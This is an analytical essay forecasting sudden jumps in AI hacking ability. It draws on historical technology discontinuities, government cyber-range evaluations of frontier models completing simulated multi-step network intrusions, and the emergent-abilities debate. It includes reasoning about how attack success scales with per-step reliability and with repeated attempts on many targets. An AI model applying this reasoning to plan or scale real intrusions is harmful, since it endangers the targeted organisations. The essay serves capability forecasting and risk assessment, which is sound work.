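The share of past progress that came from jumps can also yield a forecast, if we assume a size for a typical jump. AI Impacts found that large robust discontinuities accounted for 16% of progress, measured logarithmically so that every doubling counts the same. A time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months doubles about 2.6 times a year. If 16% of those doublings come from jumps, and a typical jump is a fourfold gain (two doublings), there will be a jump about every five years.

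| Basis of the forecast | Historical rate | Chance of a jump in one year of AI progress (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 0.1% per year | 0.1% |
| New data points | 1.4% each | 13% with ten releases |
| Doublings | 16% of doublings | 18% with a 4.7-month doubling time |

No AI model could gain a literal century of progress at these doubling times, so the rates can only be used to estimate the frequency of jumps that are comparably exceptional in another way, such as a fourfold gain like that of the first Atlantic flight.

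None of the three estimates is simply correct. The yearly rate assumes that a jump is as likely in a year of AI development as in a year of seventeenth-century shipbuilding, although far more people are now trying far more things. The rate per data point makes the forecast depend too much on how often companies release models. If they released models twice as often and improved each one half as much, the forecast would nearly double even though the technology was advancing no faster. The 13% also assumes that all ten models set records. If only four did, the chance would be about 5.5%.

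Historical evidence on whether faster progress brings more jumps is limited. Most of the discontinuities AI Impacts found happened after 1800, but Grace notes that they don't seem to have become obviously more frequent since then. Of nine robust discontinuous events since 1900, seven happened by 1960. If jumps came in proportion to new records or to doublings, one might expect more of them in the last sixty years. This favours the yearly rate, but only weakly, because better records since 1800 affect the counts and the researchers did not follow every trend to the present. Grace lists the relation between jumps and the speed of progress as an open question.

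Correcting for selection bias lowers all three forecasts. Large robust discontinuities appeared in 32% of AI Impacts' trends and in an estimated 8% of Sempere's technologies. If the trends people suggest jump four times as often as others, the 1.4% falls to 0.35%, and the chance over ten releases falls from 13% to about 3.4% (own arithmetic). The comparison is weak because Sempere's figure is for whole technologies and is partly derived from AI Impacts' figure. But 3.4% is more than thirty times the yearly rate, so the choice of denominator matters more than the correction for bias.

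AI Impacts calculated the yearly rate by working out a rate for each trend and then averaging those rates. Dividing the total number of discontinuities by the total number of years across all trends gives about 0.02% a year instead.

The two methods disagree because pooling gives most of the weight to very long trends. For example, if one trend has one jump in 100 years and another has one in 4,900 years, their separate rates are 1% and 0.02% a year, with a mean of about 0.5%. Pooled, they have two jumps in 5,000 years, or 0.04% a year. AI Impacts cautions that very long trends often begin with thousands of years of poor data, so the mean of the separate rates is probably the better guide to a modern technology.

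### Watching fifteen benchmarks

All of these figures are for one metric chosen in advance. In practice people follow many cyber tests and pay attention to whichever one moved most. If fifteen metrics each have a 1.4% chance of a jump when a new model comes out, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them jumps is

1 − (1 − 0.014)^15 ≈ 19%.

After ten such releases it is about 88% (own arithmetic). Someone who looks at every benchmark should expect to see a jump somewhere most years, even if each trend jumps very rarely.

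Scores on real benchmarks are correlated because the same model takes all the tests. If it has become much better at writing exploits, several scores will rise together. The chance of at least one jump per release falls back to 1.4% if all fifteen tests always jump together, and is about 5.5% if they behave like four independent tests. Historical metrics also overlapped, so ten events produced fourteen large robust discontinuities. That ratio understates the normal overlap because AI Impacts deliberately left out metrics very close to ones it already knew had jumped.

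A commenter on Sempere's post made a related argument about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Others had been discussing whether it was a discontinuity in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The commenter replied that a model on trend in perplexity could still have jumped in reasoning or writing code, and that a jump in any strategically important ability would count. The commenter doubted that GPT-3 had jumped in any such ability.

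This is a good reason to watch many abilities, but watching many also makes it easier to find a jump by searching for one. A forecast that "some cyber benchmark will jump" therefore needs a much higher probability than one that names the benchmark, and a reader who sees a single spectacular score should ask how many other tests the model was given. Picking out that score after seeing the results creates the same selection problem as the ninety suggestions.

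### What tends to follow a jump

Fifteen of the 38 historical trends had a relatively sharp change in their rate of progress. In fourteen of the fifteen, at least one of those changes coincided with a discontinuity. Grace concludes that if the relationship is real, a discontinuity makes further fast progress much more likely.

Airspeed jumped in 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, set a record 19 years ahead of the trend. Average growth in the record rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year. The intensity of the brightest artificial light had been growing by around half a percent a year until 1943, when argon flashes put it roughly a thousand years ahead of the trend. Over the next 65 years it grew by an average of 90% a year. Grace did not consider the 1943 jump robust, because the earlier trend was too unclear.

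Faster progress doesn't always last. The height of the tallest known structure rose from 5 to 13 metres over seven thousand years, and then the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres. Within about a century, the Egyptians had broken the record four more times and reached 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.

Grace describes the association as a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it, and says the numbers may be slightly off because nobody measured them carefully. Part of the association may also come from the method. When a trend speeds up, the method compares the first fast record with the old, slow pace, so that record easily counts as a discontinuity even if no single invention was exceptional.

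Of the fifteen trends that changed pace, fourteen had a discontinuity at the same time. This figure is easily mistaken for how often a discontinuity comes with a change of pace, which is what a forecaster needs to know after a jump. Twenty trends had discontinuities, and 14 of those (70%, own arithmetic) changed pace at the same time. The chance for any one discontinuity is probably lower, because many trends had several and only one of them had to coincide with a change of pace.

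A second large jump is less likely than faster growth. Only two of the twelve trends with a large robust discontinuity had another. The speed of messages across the Atlantic jumped with each of two telegraph cables, and the speed of military payloads jumped with the first flight and then with the missile. AI Impacts also reports that, in trends with at least one large robust discontinuity, 4.9% of data points were such discontinuities. That figure includes each trend's first jump, so it is not the chance that the next record will be a second one.

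After a surprising AI score, a forecaster should take seriously the possibility that the doubling time has shortened, while still giving some weight to the old one. AI Impacts' rule is to wait for two fast points before adopting a new trend. Following it causes little delay here, because two more leading models may arrive within a few months.

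## What caused the historical jumps, and whether the same causes act in AI hacking

Four of the ten events behind the large robust discontinuities have causes that could plausibly act in AI hacking: the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the intercontinental missile, nuclear weapons and the Paris Gun. For the flight, the missile and nuclear weapons, a well-informed observer could have roughly estimated the size of the jump six to sixteen years ahead. Only people inside the German war effort had warning of the Paris Gun, and they had about sixteen months.

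Two causes in AI hacking most closely resemble the historical ones: some attacks count only when every step is complete, and gains in general coding ability also raise hacking skill. Forecasters can watch both, but they will probably get months of warning rather than years.

### A threshold on another dimension

For about eighty years before the First World War, passenger liners held the transatlantic speed record, which shipping lines prized, and raised it a little at a time. The first powered aircraft flights, in 1903, covered only hundreds of feet, while a nonstop ocean crossing meant flying about 1,600 miles. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified Vickers Vimy bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in around 16 hours. AI Impacts gives their average speed as 106 knots, about four times the liners' record.

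Aircraft had improved much more gradually. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' machine of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly what the fastest liner averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Aircraft then became about four times faster in sixteen years, a doubling every eight years (own arithmetic). None of that progress counted towards the Atlantic record until a plane could fly far enough, so the size of the jump depended on how long that took. If aircraft had managed the distance in 1910, they would have beaten the liners by much less.

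An observer could have estimated the size of the coming jump from how fast aircraft flew, and its approximate date from how far they flew. Preparations for the flight were a more direct sign. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large cash prize for crossing the Atlantic and suspended it during the war, and several teams were preparing to fly once peace came.

A cyber range has a similar threshold if testers count only end-to-end success. An attempt at "The Last Ones" that completes 31 of the 32 steps would then score the same as one that completes none. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The average number of steps rose by just over a third, while the share of attempts that completed the attack rose from zero to 30%.

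AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", matches the flight even more closely, because a model must get through ordinary office systems before it reaches the industrial equipment. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April got stuck in the office systems, so AISI cautioned that its failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial systems. Any skill it had at that could not affect the result, just as an aircraft's speed could not affect the Atlantic record while it lacked the fuel to cross. According to AISI, a newer checkpoint of the same model then completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts, so the success rate jumped without a new model release.

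Completing every step matters less in a real attack than on the test. An intruder who gets halfway through a company's network may already have found something worth stealing, whereas a plane that comes down 100 miles short of Ireland has achieved nothing. If partial attacks are useful, harm can increase gradually even while the number of complete attacks stays at zero and then rises suddenly.

Forecasters can watch the average number of completed steps, the best single attempt, and the places where attempts stall. AISI publishes a chart they can use for this, which shows the average and the range from worst to best attempt at each token budget, with lines marking the milestones of the attack. The best attempt is especially useful because one attempt that almost finishes is a clearer warning than many that stop halfway. These figures are poor at predicting dates because the steps differ in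 difficulty, so a model that has completed 16 of 32 steps may be much less than halfway to success.

This cause does predict jumps. If a test gives credit only for a complete chain of steps and models are getting further along it, complete attacks will probably appear quite suddenly, partly because the models are more skilled and partly because of the arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring.

### A faster trend coming up from below

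In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7 Semyorka, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. Until then the quickest way to deliver a weapon across the Atlantic was by piloted aircraft, and the Lockheed Constellation of 1945 held the record at 288 knots (about 331 miles per hour). Early missiles travelled at around 11,000 miles per hour, which cut the minimum time between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to about 24 minutes.

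A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its path, like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed when the engine stops. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, range grows with the square of that speed. AI Impacts calculates that a missile moving forwards at 2,314 knots would land less than 300 kilometres away. Grace estimates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. Any ballistic missile that crossed the ocean would therefore beat the aeroplane record by a factor of more than twenty.

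The same missile, the R-7, was unremarkable for altitude, a measure on which rockets already held the record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) finds that a series of rockets reached successively greater heights between 1946 and 1957, ending with the R-7, with no surprising progress over the period as a whole. The researchers are quite unsure how high the R-7 went, but even their upper limit of 3,000 kilometres would add only four years of unexpected progress, compared with about 500 years for the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

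Grace argues that someone who watched both trends could have forecast the jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, and a rocket had to fly far faster than the plane speed record to cross the ocean. There would have been no jump if rocket speeds had risen only as fast as plane speeds, and planes had reached missile speeds by the time a rocket could cross. But by the early 1950s an observer could have seen that this was not happening.

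Altitude records could also be used to estimate roughly how close a new transatlantic record was. Under the same simplifications, a rocket that climbs to a height h when fired straight up can travel about 2h along the ground when fired at 45 degrees. A V-2, the German rocket of the Second World War, reached about 175 kilometres in a vertical launch in 1944, implying a range of about 350 kilometres. Grace's 7,000 knots corresponds to a crossing of about 2,600 kilometres, so a rocket capable of it could climb to about 1,300 kilometres (own arithmetic). As altitude records approached that height, a forecaster had good reason to expect a new transatlantic record soon.

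This was harder than it looks in hindsight, because the forecaster also had to pick out rockets from all the other technologies that might one day cross an ocean.

For AI hacking, the faster trend would be general ability at coding, reasoning and working for long periods without help. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* says AISI suggested in its GPT-5.5 report that more increases could follow quickly if offensive skill is emerging as a by-product of gains in these abilities. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* says AISI concluded that offensive skill is emerging this way. The conditional version fits the evidence better, because the evidence has at least one other explanation.

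If hacking skill comes from general ability, it should grow at about the same rate as related skills, and it does. METR, a research non-profit, estimates time horizons for software engineering much as AISI does for hacking. AISI calculates from METR's results that the software horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Its own estimate for hacking, made before Mythos Preview, was 4.7 months, and ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 when any single model is left out. These estimates are not precise enough to tell the two rates apart. Models from two companies also completed "The Last Ones" within weeks of each other, which supports the view that hacking skill is a by-product of general ability. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

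However, the same pattern could arise if both companies had deliberately trained their models on security tasks. The two kinds of test also overlap, since AISI describes software engineering as a related but broader set of skills. To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to compare similar models trained with and without security material. If hacking skill rose just as much without it, the by-product view would be right, and developers could not avoid the risk by leaving it out.

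Even if the by-product view is correct, hacking scores need not jump. Rockets caused a jump because they overtook something slower. On AISI's time horizons, each new model is compared only with earlier models of the same kind, and two trends that double every four or five months will rise together without crossing. A crossing is more likely on measures where people and older tools still hold the record, such as the cost of a thorough security test or the number of serious flaws that researchers find in a year. On those measures, AI could improve for years without affecting the record and then pass it quickly. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models, which may be an early sign of such a crossing.

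Coding scores are the obvious leading indicator of hacking ability, but they give much less warning than rocket altitudes did. Fifteen years passed between the first successful V-2 and the R-7, whereas a new AI model's coding and hacking abilities arrive together. To get useful warning, forecasters have to extend the coding trend to future models. Suppose a hacking feat seems to require a software time horizon of 16 hours, and the best model has reached 4. That is two doublings away, or about eight months at METR's pace (own arithmetic).

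Of the four causes, this one is arguably the most useful for predicting a jump, but only if the forecaster has found a measure on which AI does not yet lead and knows roughly how much general ability AI would need to take the lead.

### A new phenomenon and a great deal of money

Weight for weight, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT to about twice as powerful over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

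*What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) begins with the energy stored in different materials. A kilogram of TNT holds 4.6 megajoules. Compressed hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel in the paper's table, holds 142, and uranium holds about 80 million. The table lists nothing between hydrogen and tritium, the weakest nuclear material, which holds about 4,000 times as much energy per kilogram as hydrogen (own arithmetic).

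An energy gap does not guarantee a jump, because the first version of a powerful technology can be very inefficient. Jet-propelled cars seem capable of much higher speeds than cars with ordinary engines, but the first ones to pass the old record beat it only slightly, and the cars kept improving from there. Early nuclear weapons could in principle also have started out no better than TNT. Grace thinks they didn't because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, the critical mass, so a weak first version was not really possible.

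A commenter objected that nuclear weapons can be very small, citing the Davy Crockett, an American device equivalent to only 10 tons of TNT. Another replied that its power for its weight was still much more like that of other nuclear weapons, and that what mattered was whether a weak bomb would have been much easier to build. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the jump to the energy gap, not directly to the chain reaction. The role of critical mass is disputed, but both accounts rely on the energy gap, which physicists could have calculated in advance.

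People who compare AI to nuclear weapons often mean something other than the jump in the power of bombs. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, explains that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the analogy to describe how quickly a single pile of nuclear material goes from almost inert to extremely reactive. The two events are separate, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

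The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear bombs, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Grace argues that the money mostly affected when the progress happened, not how large it was. If governments had spent a tiny amount every year for centuries, they would have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then, suddenly, powerful ones. Explosive energy per dollar may not have improved at all. AI Impacts estimates that each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while TNT itself cost a little over $10,000 per ton. Spreading the development costs over the nine bombs built by 1946 raises the nuclear figure to about $111,000 per ton. The comparison is rough, partly because the TNT figure leaves out the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb.

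In about 1939, physicists came to think that nuclear weapons were plausible, and Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt about them that August. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* dates the real start of the project to September 1942, less than three years before the successful test of July 1945. It also argues that the cost of any particular advance falls exponentially over time, and that the bomb had only just become possible when the project began. An observer in 1939 could have known that any bomb would be enormously powerful, but to predict that it would arrive in 1945, they would also have had to foresee the war and how much the United States would spend.

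Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering, are the best candidate for a new phenomenon in AI. OpenAI's o1-preview was among the earliest, in late 2024, and AISI starts its 4.7-month trend with this generation. These models seem to have changed how fast hacking ability grows, which makes them more like jet cars than nuclear weapons. According to AISI, no model could complete an expert-level capture-the-flag task before April 2025, several months after reasoning models appeared, and Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of such tasks a year later. There is also no known equivalent of critical mass that would stop a developer from building a slightly better model first.

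New scientific phenomena rarely cause jumps. High-temperature superconductors, another of the ten large robust events, also involved a surprise in basic science. But Grace estimated from a quick look through a list of scientific advances that the twentieth century had about 70 of similar importance, although probably far fewer that immediately gave people a new ability. Penicillin was on the list, and AI Impacts found no discontinuity from it.

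The counterpart to the spending is the token budget, since running a model for longer costs more. On AISI's cyber ranges, models kept completing more steps as their budgets grew, up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that they would go further with more. With the bomb, by contrast, a small budget would have produced nothing. A sudden increase in spending can produce a sudden increase in scores, but a forecaster can estimate its size from how scores rose with smaller budgets. Scores should also be reported with their costs. If a model completes twice as many attacks with forty times the tokens, its best performance may have jumped while its performance per dollar fell, as may have happened with explosives.

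Forecasters can watch for new training methods and for budgets that grow much faster than usual. Budgets are more useful, because a new phenomenon, such as a new training method, mostly explains jumps in AI only after they happen. AI has no equivalent of a table of energies from which to calculate how much a new method will improve performance. Reasoning models help to explain why progress became faster after 2024, but someone who read about the method when it was new could not have worked out that hacking horizons would double every 4.7 months.

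### A feat that nobody had thought worth doing

The Paris Gun fired shells 42.3 kilometres into the air in 1918. AI Impacts counts this as a 227-year discontinuity in the altitude that man-made objects had reached. The previous record that its researchers found belonged to a German naval gun of 1914, whose shells reached about 17 kilometres, so the new gun raised the record by a factor of 2.5. (Grace's summary gives the old record as around a mile, but that must be a mistake, since a balloon had reached 7,280 metres in 1803.)

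The Germans built the Paris Gun to shell Paris from behind their own lines, about 75 miles away, and its shells went very high only because they had to travel so far. It was a bad weapon by ordinary standards. Each barrel wore out after about 60 shots, and every shell had to be slightly wider than the last to fit. Porter (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, reports that only 183 of almost 370 rounds landed in the city, killing 256 people. Porter calls the gun a very expensive propaganda weapon and thinks the money would have been much better spent on conventional heavy artillery. Dutrône (2014), in *Paris Guns*, agrees that the guns were meant to break French morale and failed to do so.

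Grace suggests that such a gun might have been feasible for some time, and that nobody had built one because it wasn't worth the trouble. If so, the jump came from a change in what people wanted, with little change in what they could do. The speed of the project supports this. The arms manufacturer Krupp proposed the gun in late 1916, the army allowed 14 months, and the first shells fell on Paris in March 1918. The engineers started from surplus naval guns.

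But "for some time" may mean only a few years. According to History of War's *Paris Gun*, the idea came from trials in which shells flew much farther than calculated because they had climbed into thin air that hardly slowed them. The gun also posed new engineering problems. Krupp's largest machine could cut spiral grooves in barrels up to 18 metres long, but the design needed at least 24, so the engineers bolted on a smooth extension and built a frame to stop the barrel from drooping. The gun needed a recent discovery and some difficult engineering as well as a reason to build it.

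The *Great Eastern* is a purer example of ambition exceeding demand. Its owners never filled its cargo holds, and it lost money for years before a new company bought it to lay telegraph cable.

In AI, the equivalent is an ability that a model already has but nobody has drawn out or paid to use. In a small but clear example from AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 failed some of its attempts at one of the six longest tasks under the usual token cap, then solved it every time when AISI removed the cap. The same model scored higher because the testers spent more. AISI also uses a simple scaffold (the software that lets a model run commands and see the results) and says a better one would raise scores. An outsider with a large budget and a good scaffold could therefore announce a result far above the published trend without a new model.

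Unused ability cannot explain every gain. On "The Last Ones", AISI gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 the same 100 million tokens and the same number of attempts, and Mythos Preview completed six more steps on average. A larger budget of tokens or attempts therefore did not cause the difference, though a scaffold designed for Opus 4.6 might improve its results.

The Germans developed the Paris Gun in such secrecy that few people could have predicted it. Unused ability in AI is easier to measure, at least for people with access to the models. Testers can give last year's models today's scaffolds and ten times the tokens, and see how far their scores rise. A large rise would show that the models have unused ability, and that the next apparent jump might need only money and a motive. Because testers cannot easily tell who has the motive, these tests can help estimate how large a sudden gain could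 be, but they are close to useless for predicting when someone will choose to make it.

Jumps also seem more likely in measures that people are not trying hard to improve. Grace's collection includes 16 trends in what AI Impacts calls product features, meaning qualities of a product that are not its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These trends had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, counting those that are not robust, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. AI Impacts sees weak support for the same idea in the Atlantic crossings, where progress was more incremental while shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband than later, when airlines cared less about the record. One explanation is that when people are already trying hard to improve something, they take each small gain as soon as it becomes possible, so the gains don't build up into a large jump.

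Whether hacking skill is such a neglected feature depends on what AI developers are trying to improve. If it is mainly a by-product of better coding, it resembles the height of the Paris Gun's shells, and we should expect it to jump more often than coding ability does. Frequent testing alone does not change this, because developers can measure a skill without working to improve it. If they train for hacking directly, perhaps to sell security tools, progress should become smoother.

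## How the choice of metric creates or hides a jump

Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per kilogram, but they may not have improved explosive energy per dollar at all. Someone tracking only the cost of explosions would have had little reason to call 1945 a turning point.

The energy figure is fairly robust. AI Impacts still gets more than 3,000 years if it assumes a straight-line trend, or if it leaves out gunpowder, the oldest explosive in its data. The cost comparison is much weaker, because the prices for conventional explosives date from around 1920 and AI Impacts found no price series long enough to calculate a trend. At those prices, and excluding development costs, an early bomb cost somewhat more than TNT for the same energy, and three times as much as ammonium nitrate, a cheaper explosive that manufacturers mixed with TNT. The cost per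 unit of energy may have fallen sharply later. An American plan from 2013 for 3,000 new or refurbished weapons works out at very roughly $400 per ton of TNT equivalent, about a fortieth of the 1940s figure.

The size of the jump from the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, depends on the length of the message. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* gives the cable a discontinuity of 2,085 years for a message of 140 characters, a length the researchers chose "somewhat arbitrarily". The cable needed about 16 hours for 98 words, and Grace estimates that a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words. At that rate, a 140-character message of some 25 words would take four hours, less than a fiftieth of the ship's time, while a 700-word letter would take half the ship's time and a 1,400-word letter would save no time (own arithmetic). AI Impacts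 found no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015 on a broader measure, the amount of information people could send multiplied by the distance.

These are all reasonable metrics. A merchant waiting for the price of cotton cared about short messages, while a lawyer with a long contract was still better off sending it by ship.

### Why narrow features jump more often

AI Impacts sorted its trends by how closely each one measured what people were trying to achieve. Features, such as the size of a ship, are the least direct measures. Performance proxies, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day, roughly measure the purpose itself. Value proxies, such as the cost-effectiveness of explosives, also account for costs. It also separated products, which people use, from technical quantities, such as the energy of particles in an accelerator.

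| Type of metric | Trends | Discontinuities | Average per trend | Trends with at least one | Trends with a large one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 81% | 69% |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 50% | 38% |
| Product performance proxies | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 33% | 0% |
| All other types | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 13% | 13% |

The averages of 4.6 jumps for product features and 0.7 for everything else exaggerate the difference, because many of the jumps come from a few closely related trends. Two measures of warship size and four measures of tall structures account for at least half of the 73 jumps. A fairer comparison is the share of trends that jumped at all, which is 81% for product features and 32% for other metrics (own arithmetic). There is little evidence on value, because value proxies are so rare in the collection that AI Impacts did not give them their own row.

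Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggests that progress might be smoother on the things people care about most, partly because people take up a project as soon as it is worth its cost. If every project gets a little cheaper each year, anything that is a great bargain this year was already a good one last year, and somebody would have done it then. New technologies could still be suddenly powerful, but only if they were also very expensive. The timing of nuclear weapons doesn't fit this explanation, though they seem to match the pattern. A few years before the first bomb, even physicists mostly thought such weapons impossible, so nobody had weighed up the investment and turned it down.

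Grace's other reason is that people search hardest for small improvements in what they care about. The nuclear case fits this reason better, since armies cared more about the cost of causing destruction than about the weight of the explosive.

A broad measure is also smoother because it averages many narrow ones, whose jumps partly cancel out. If fifteen scores fluctuate independently, their average fluctuates only about a quarter as much as each score. An index such as Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI should therefore be smoother than the benchmarks in it, though less so when one strong model raises them all together. A broad record can still suddenly start rising faster if a narrow trend overtakes it, as happened when rockets overtook aircraft.

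Grace suspects that nuclear weapons may also be an exception to the general rule. One atomic bomb needed one plane, while the same destruction with ordinary bombs needed many planes and crews, which cost far more than the explosives. The full cost of destroying a city may therefore have fallen more suddenly than the cost of the explosive energy. AI hacking could be similar. If most of the money for an attack used to go on skilled people, running a model costs a small fraction of what an attack used to cost, so the cost of a complete attack could fall abruptly even while the price per token changes slowly.

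### The arithmetic of a 32-step attack

Some jumps come from the scoring rule. "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, has 32 steps. If a model succeeds at each step independently with the same probability p, and one failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing the attack is p³² and the average number of steps it completes is p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p). The table gives both (own calculations).

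| Reliability per step | Average steps completed | Attempts that complete all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 0.95 | 15.3 | 19.4% |
| 0.98 | 23.3 | 52.4% |
| 0.99 | 27.2 | 72.5% |

From the top row to the bottom row, per-step reliability rises by a tenth, the average number of steps roughly triples, and the share of complete attacks rises more than twentyfold.

This produces a steep curve with no break in it. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, and halving the failure rate doubles the time horizon. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a failure rate of 10% per step falls to 1.25% in about 14 months, and the success rate for complete attacks rises from 3% to 67% (own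 arithmetic). The time horizon grows exponentially throughout, with no discontinuity, but someone who tested only the first and last models would report a large jump.

AISI's results fit this model loosely. Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies a per-step reliability of about 0.953 and a completion rate of about 22%, but it finished none of its ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps implies 0.976 and 46%, but it finished only three. The shortfall could be luck, since an AI with a true completion rate of 22% would still fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time. It could also mean that one or two late steps are much harder than the rest, so many attempts stop before the end.

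The formula assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, which is almost certainly false. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats it only as a baseline, because an agent that recovers from a mistake can still succeed, and because one mistake changes the chance of the next. If a model with a reliability of 0.90 notices each failure and gets one more try that is just as likely to work, its effective reliability is 0.99, and the share of attacks it completes rises from 3.4% to 72.5%. If the second try works only half the time, the effective reliability is 0.95 and the share is 19.4% (own arithmetic). A model that learned to check its own work could therefore complete many more attacks on a cyber range without getting better at any single step on the first try.

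Second tries seem to succeed less often than first tries. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, a coding system, in which edits by the older model GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks produce more failed edits, so part of the difference may come from task difficulty rather than the earlier mistake.

It is unsettled whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Ord has changed his mind and now thinks the failure rate falls during a task. Zhao objects that the usual curves of success against task length cannot establish this. If some tasks are much harder per minute than others, the long tasks that a model completes are mostly easy ones, and the failure rate will appear to fall even if it is constant within every task. In four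 experiments with two open models, Zhao compared a task with a version that had twice as many steps. The models were less accurate on the shared opening steps of the longer version each time, largely because its prompt contained longer lists. A forecaster who multiplies success rates from short hacking exercises to predict a long attack may therefore overestimate the model's chance of success.

Not every threshold creates a jump. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compares time horizons at success rates of 50% and 80%. The 80% horizons are four to six times shorter, but they double every 204 days, compared with 207 days for the 50% horizons. A forecaster can therefore use either threshold and find nearly the same growth rate, as long as the threshold is the same for every model.

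### The argument over all-or-nothing scoring

AI researchers argued about this arithmetic in 2022 and 2023 over much simpler tasks than hacking. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and argued that such abilities could not be predicted just by extrapolating from the smaller models. Three-digit addition became a standard example. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, GPT-3 could not add at smaller sizes but suddenly could when it had 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

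*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) gives the best-known explanation of how a metric can create a jump. Suppose a model writes its answer one token at a time, and the probability p of getting each token right rises smoothly as models grow. If an answer counts only when all L of its tokens are right, the score is roughly p to the power L, which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. On a small set of test questions, the low early scores also show up as exactly zero, which makes the climb look even more sudden.

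Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on models of the GPT-3 family. They kept the models' answers to addition and multiplication problems but changed the scoring, so that an answer lost marks for each wrong token. The jump became a smooth rise. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, they found that the small models scored above chance. Among the abilities others had listed as emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match or multiple choice. They also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified several images correctly in a row.

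"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that researchers' analysis created some of the reported ones. It also points out that BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model that some would look like leaps by chance.

Some later work found abrupt changes that remain under a continuous score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that scores on two multiple-choice exams began to improve only once a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even when the score was the probability the model gave to the correct answer. This is more a bend in the curve, where progress starts, than a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models trained to add fell into two separate groups, good and bad,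 even under a continuous score. However, that score was the error on the worst token in each answer, so one bad digit could still give a nearly correct sum a bad score. These results make it hard to attribute every jump to the choice of metric, but they are not evidence for the many reported jumps that disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues changed the metric.

### When success really is all or nothing

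Another reply is that the jump is real even if the arithmetic is right. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it is of no use to the user. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a language model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks, especially those that need reasoning, are sequences of steps in which one mistake can ruin everything that follows.

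All-or-nothing scoring suits much of hacking. An exploit that nearly works does not give the attacker control of the program, so ExploitGym's lack of partial credit matches what a defender worries about. Such scoring suits network intrusions less well, because an attacker may find valuable data partway through. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric depends on what people care about.

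But even if each attack either succeeds or fails, the total harm depends on how many attacks people attempt. Suppose an attacker can try the 32-step attack on 100 similar and independent targets. The chance of breaking into at least one is about 8% if the reliability per step is 0.80, and 97% if it is 0.90. A tester who ran ten attempts with the stronger model would still see no complete attack about seven times in ten (own arithmetic). Harm would therefore jump while the end-to-end score was probably still zero. Real targets differ, and defenders react after the first few break-ins, but this idealised case shows why a low success rate can be a poor guide to danger when attackers can make many attempts.

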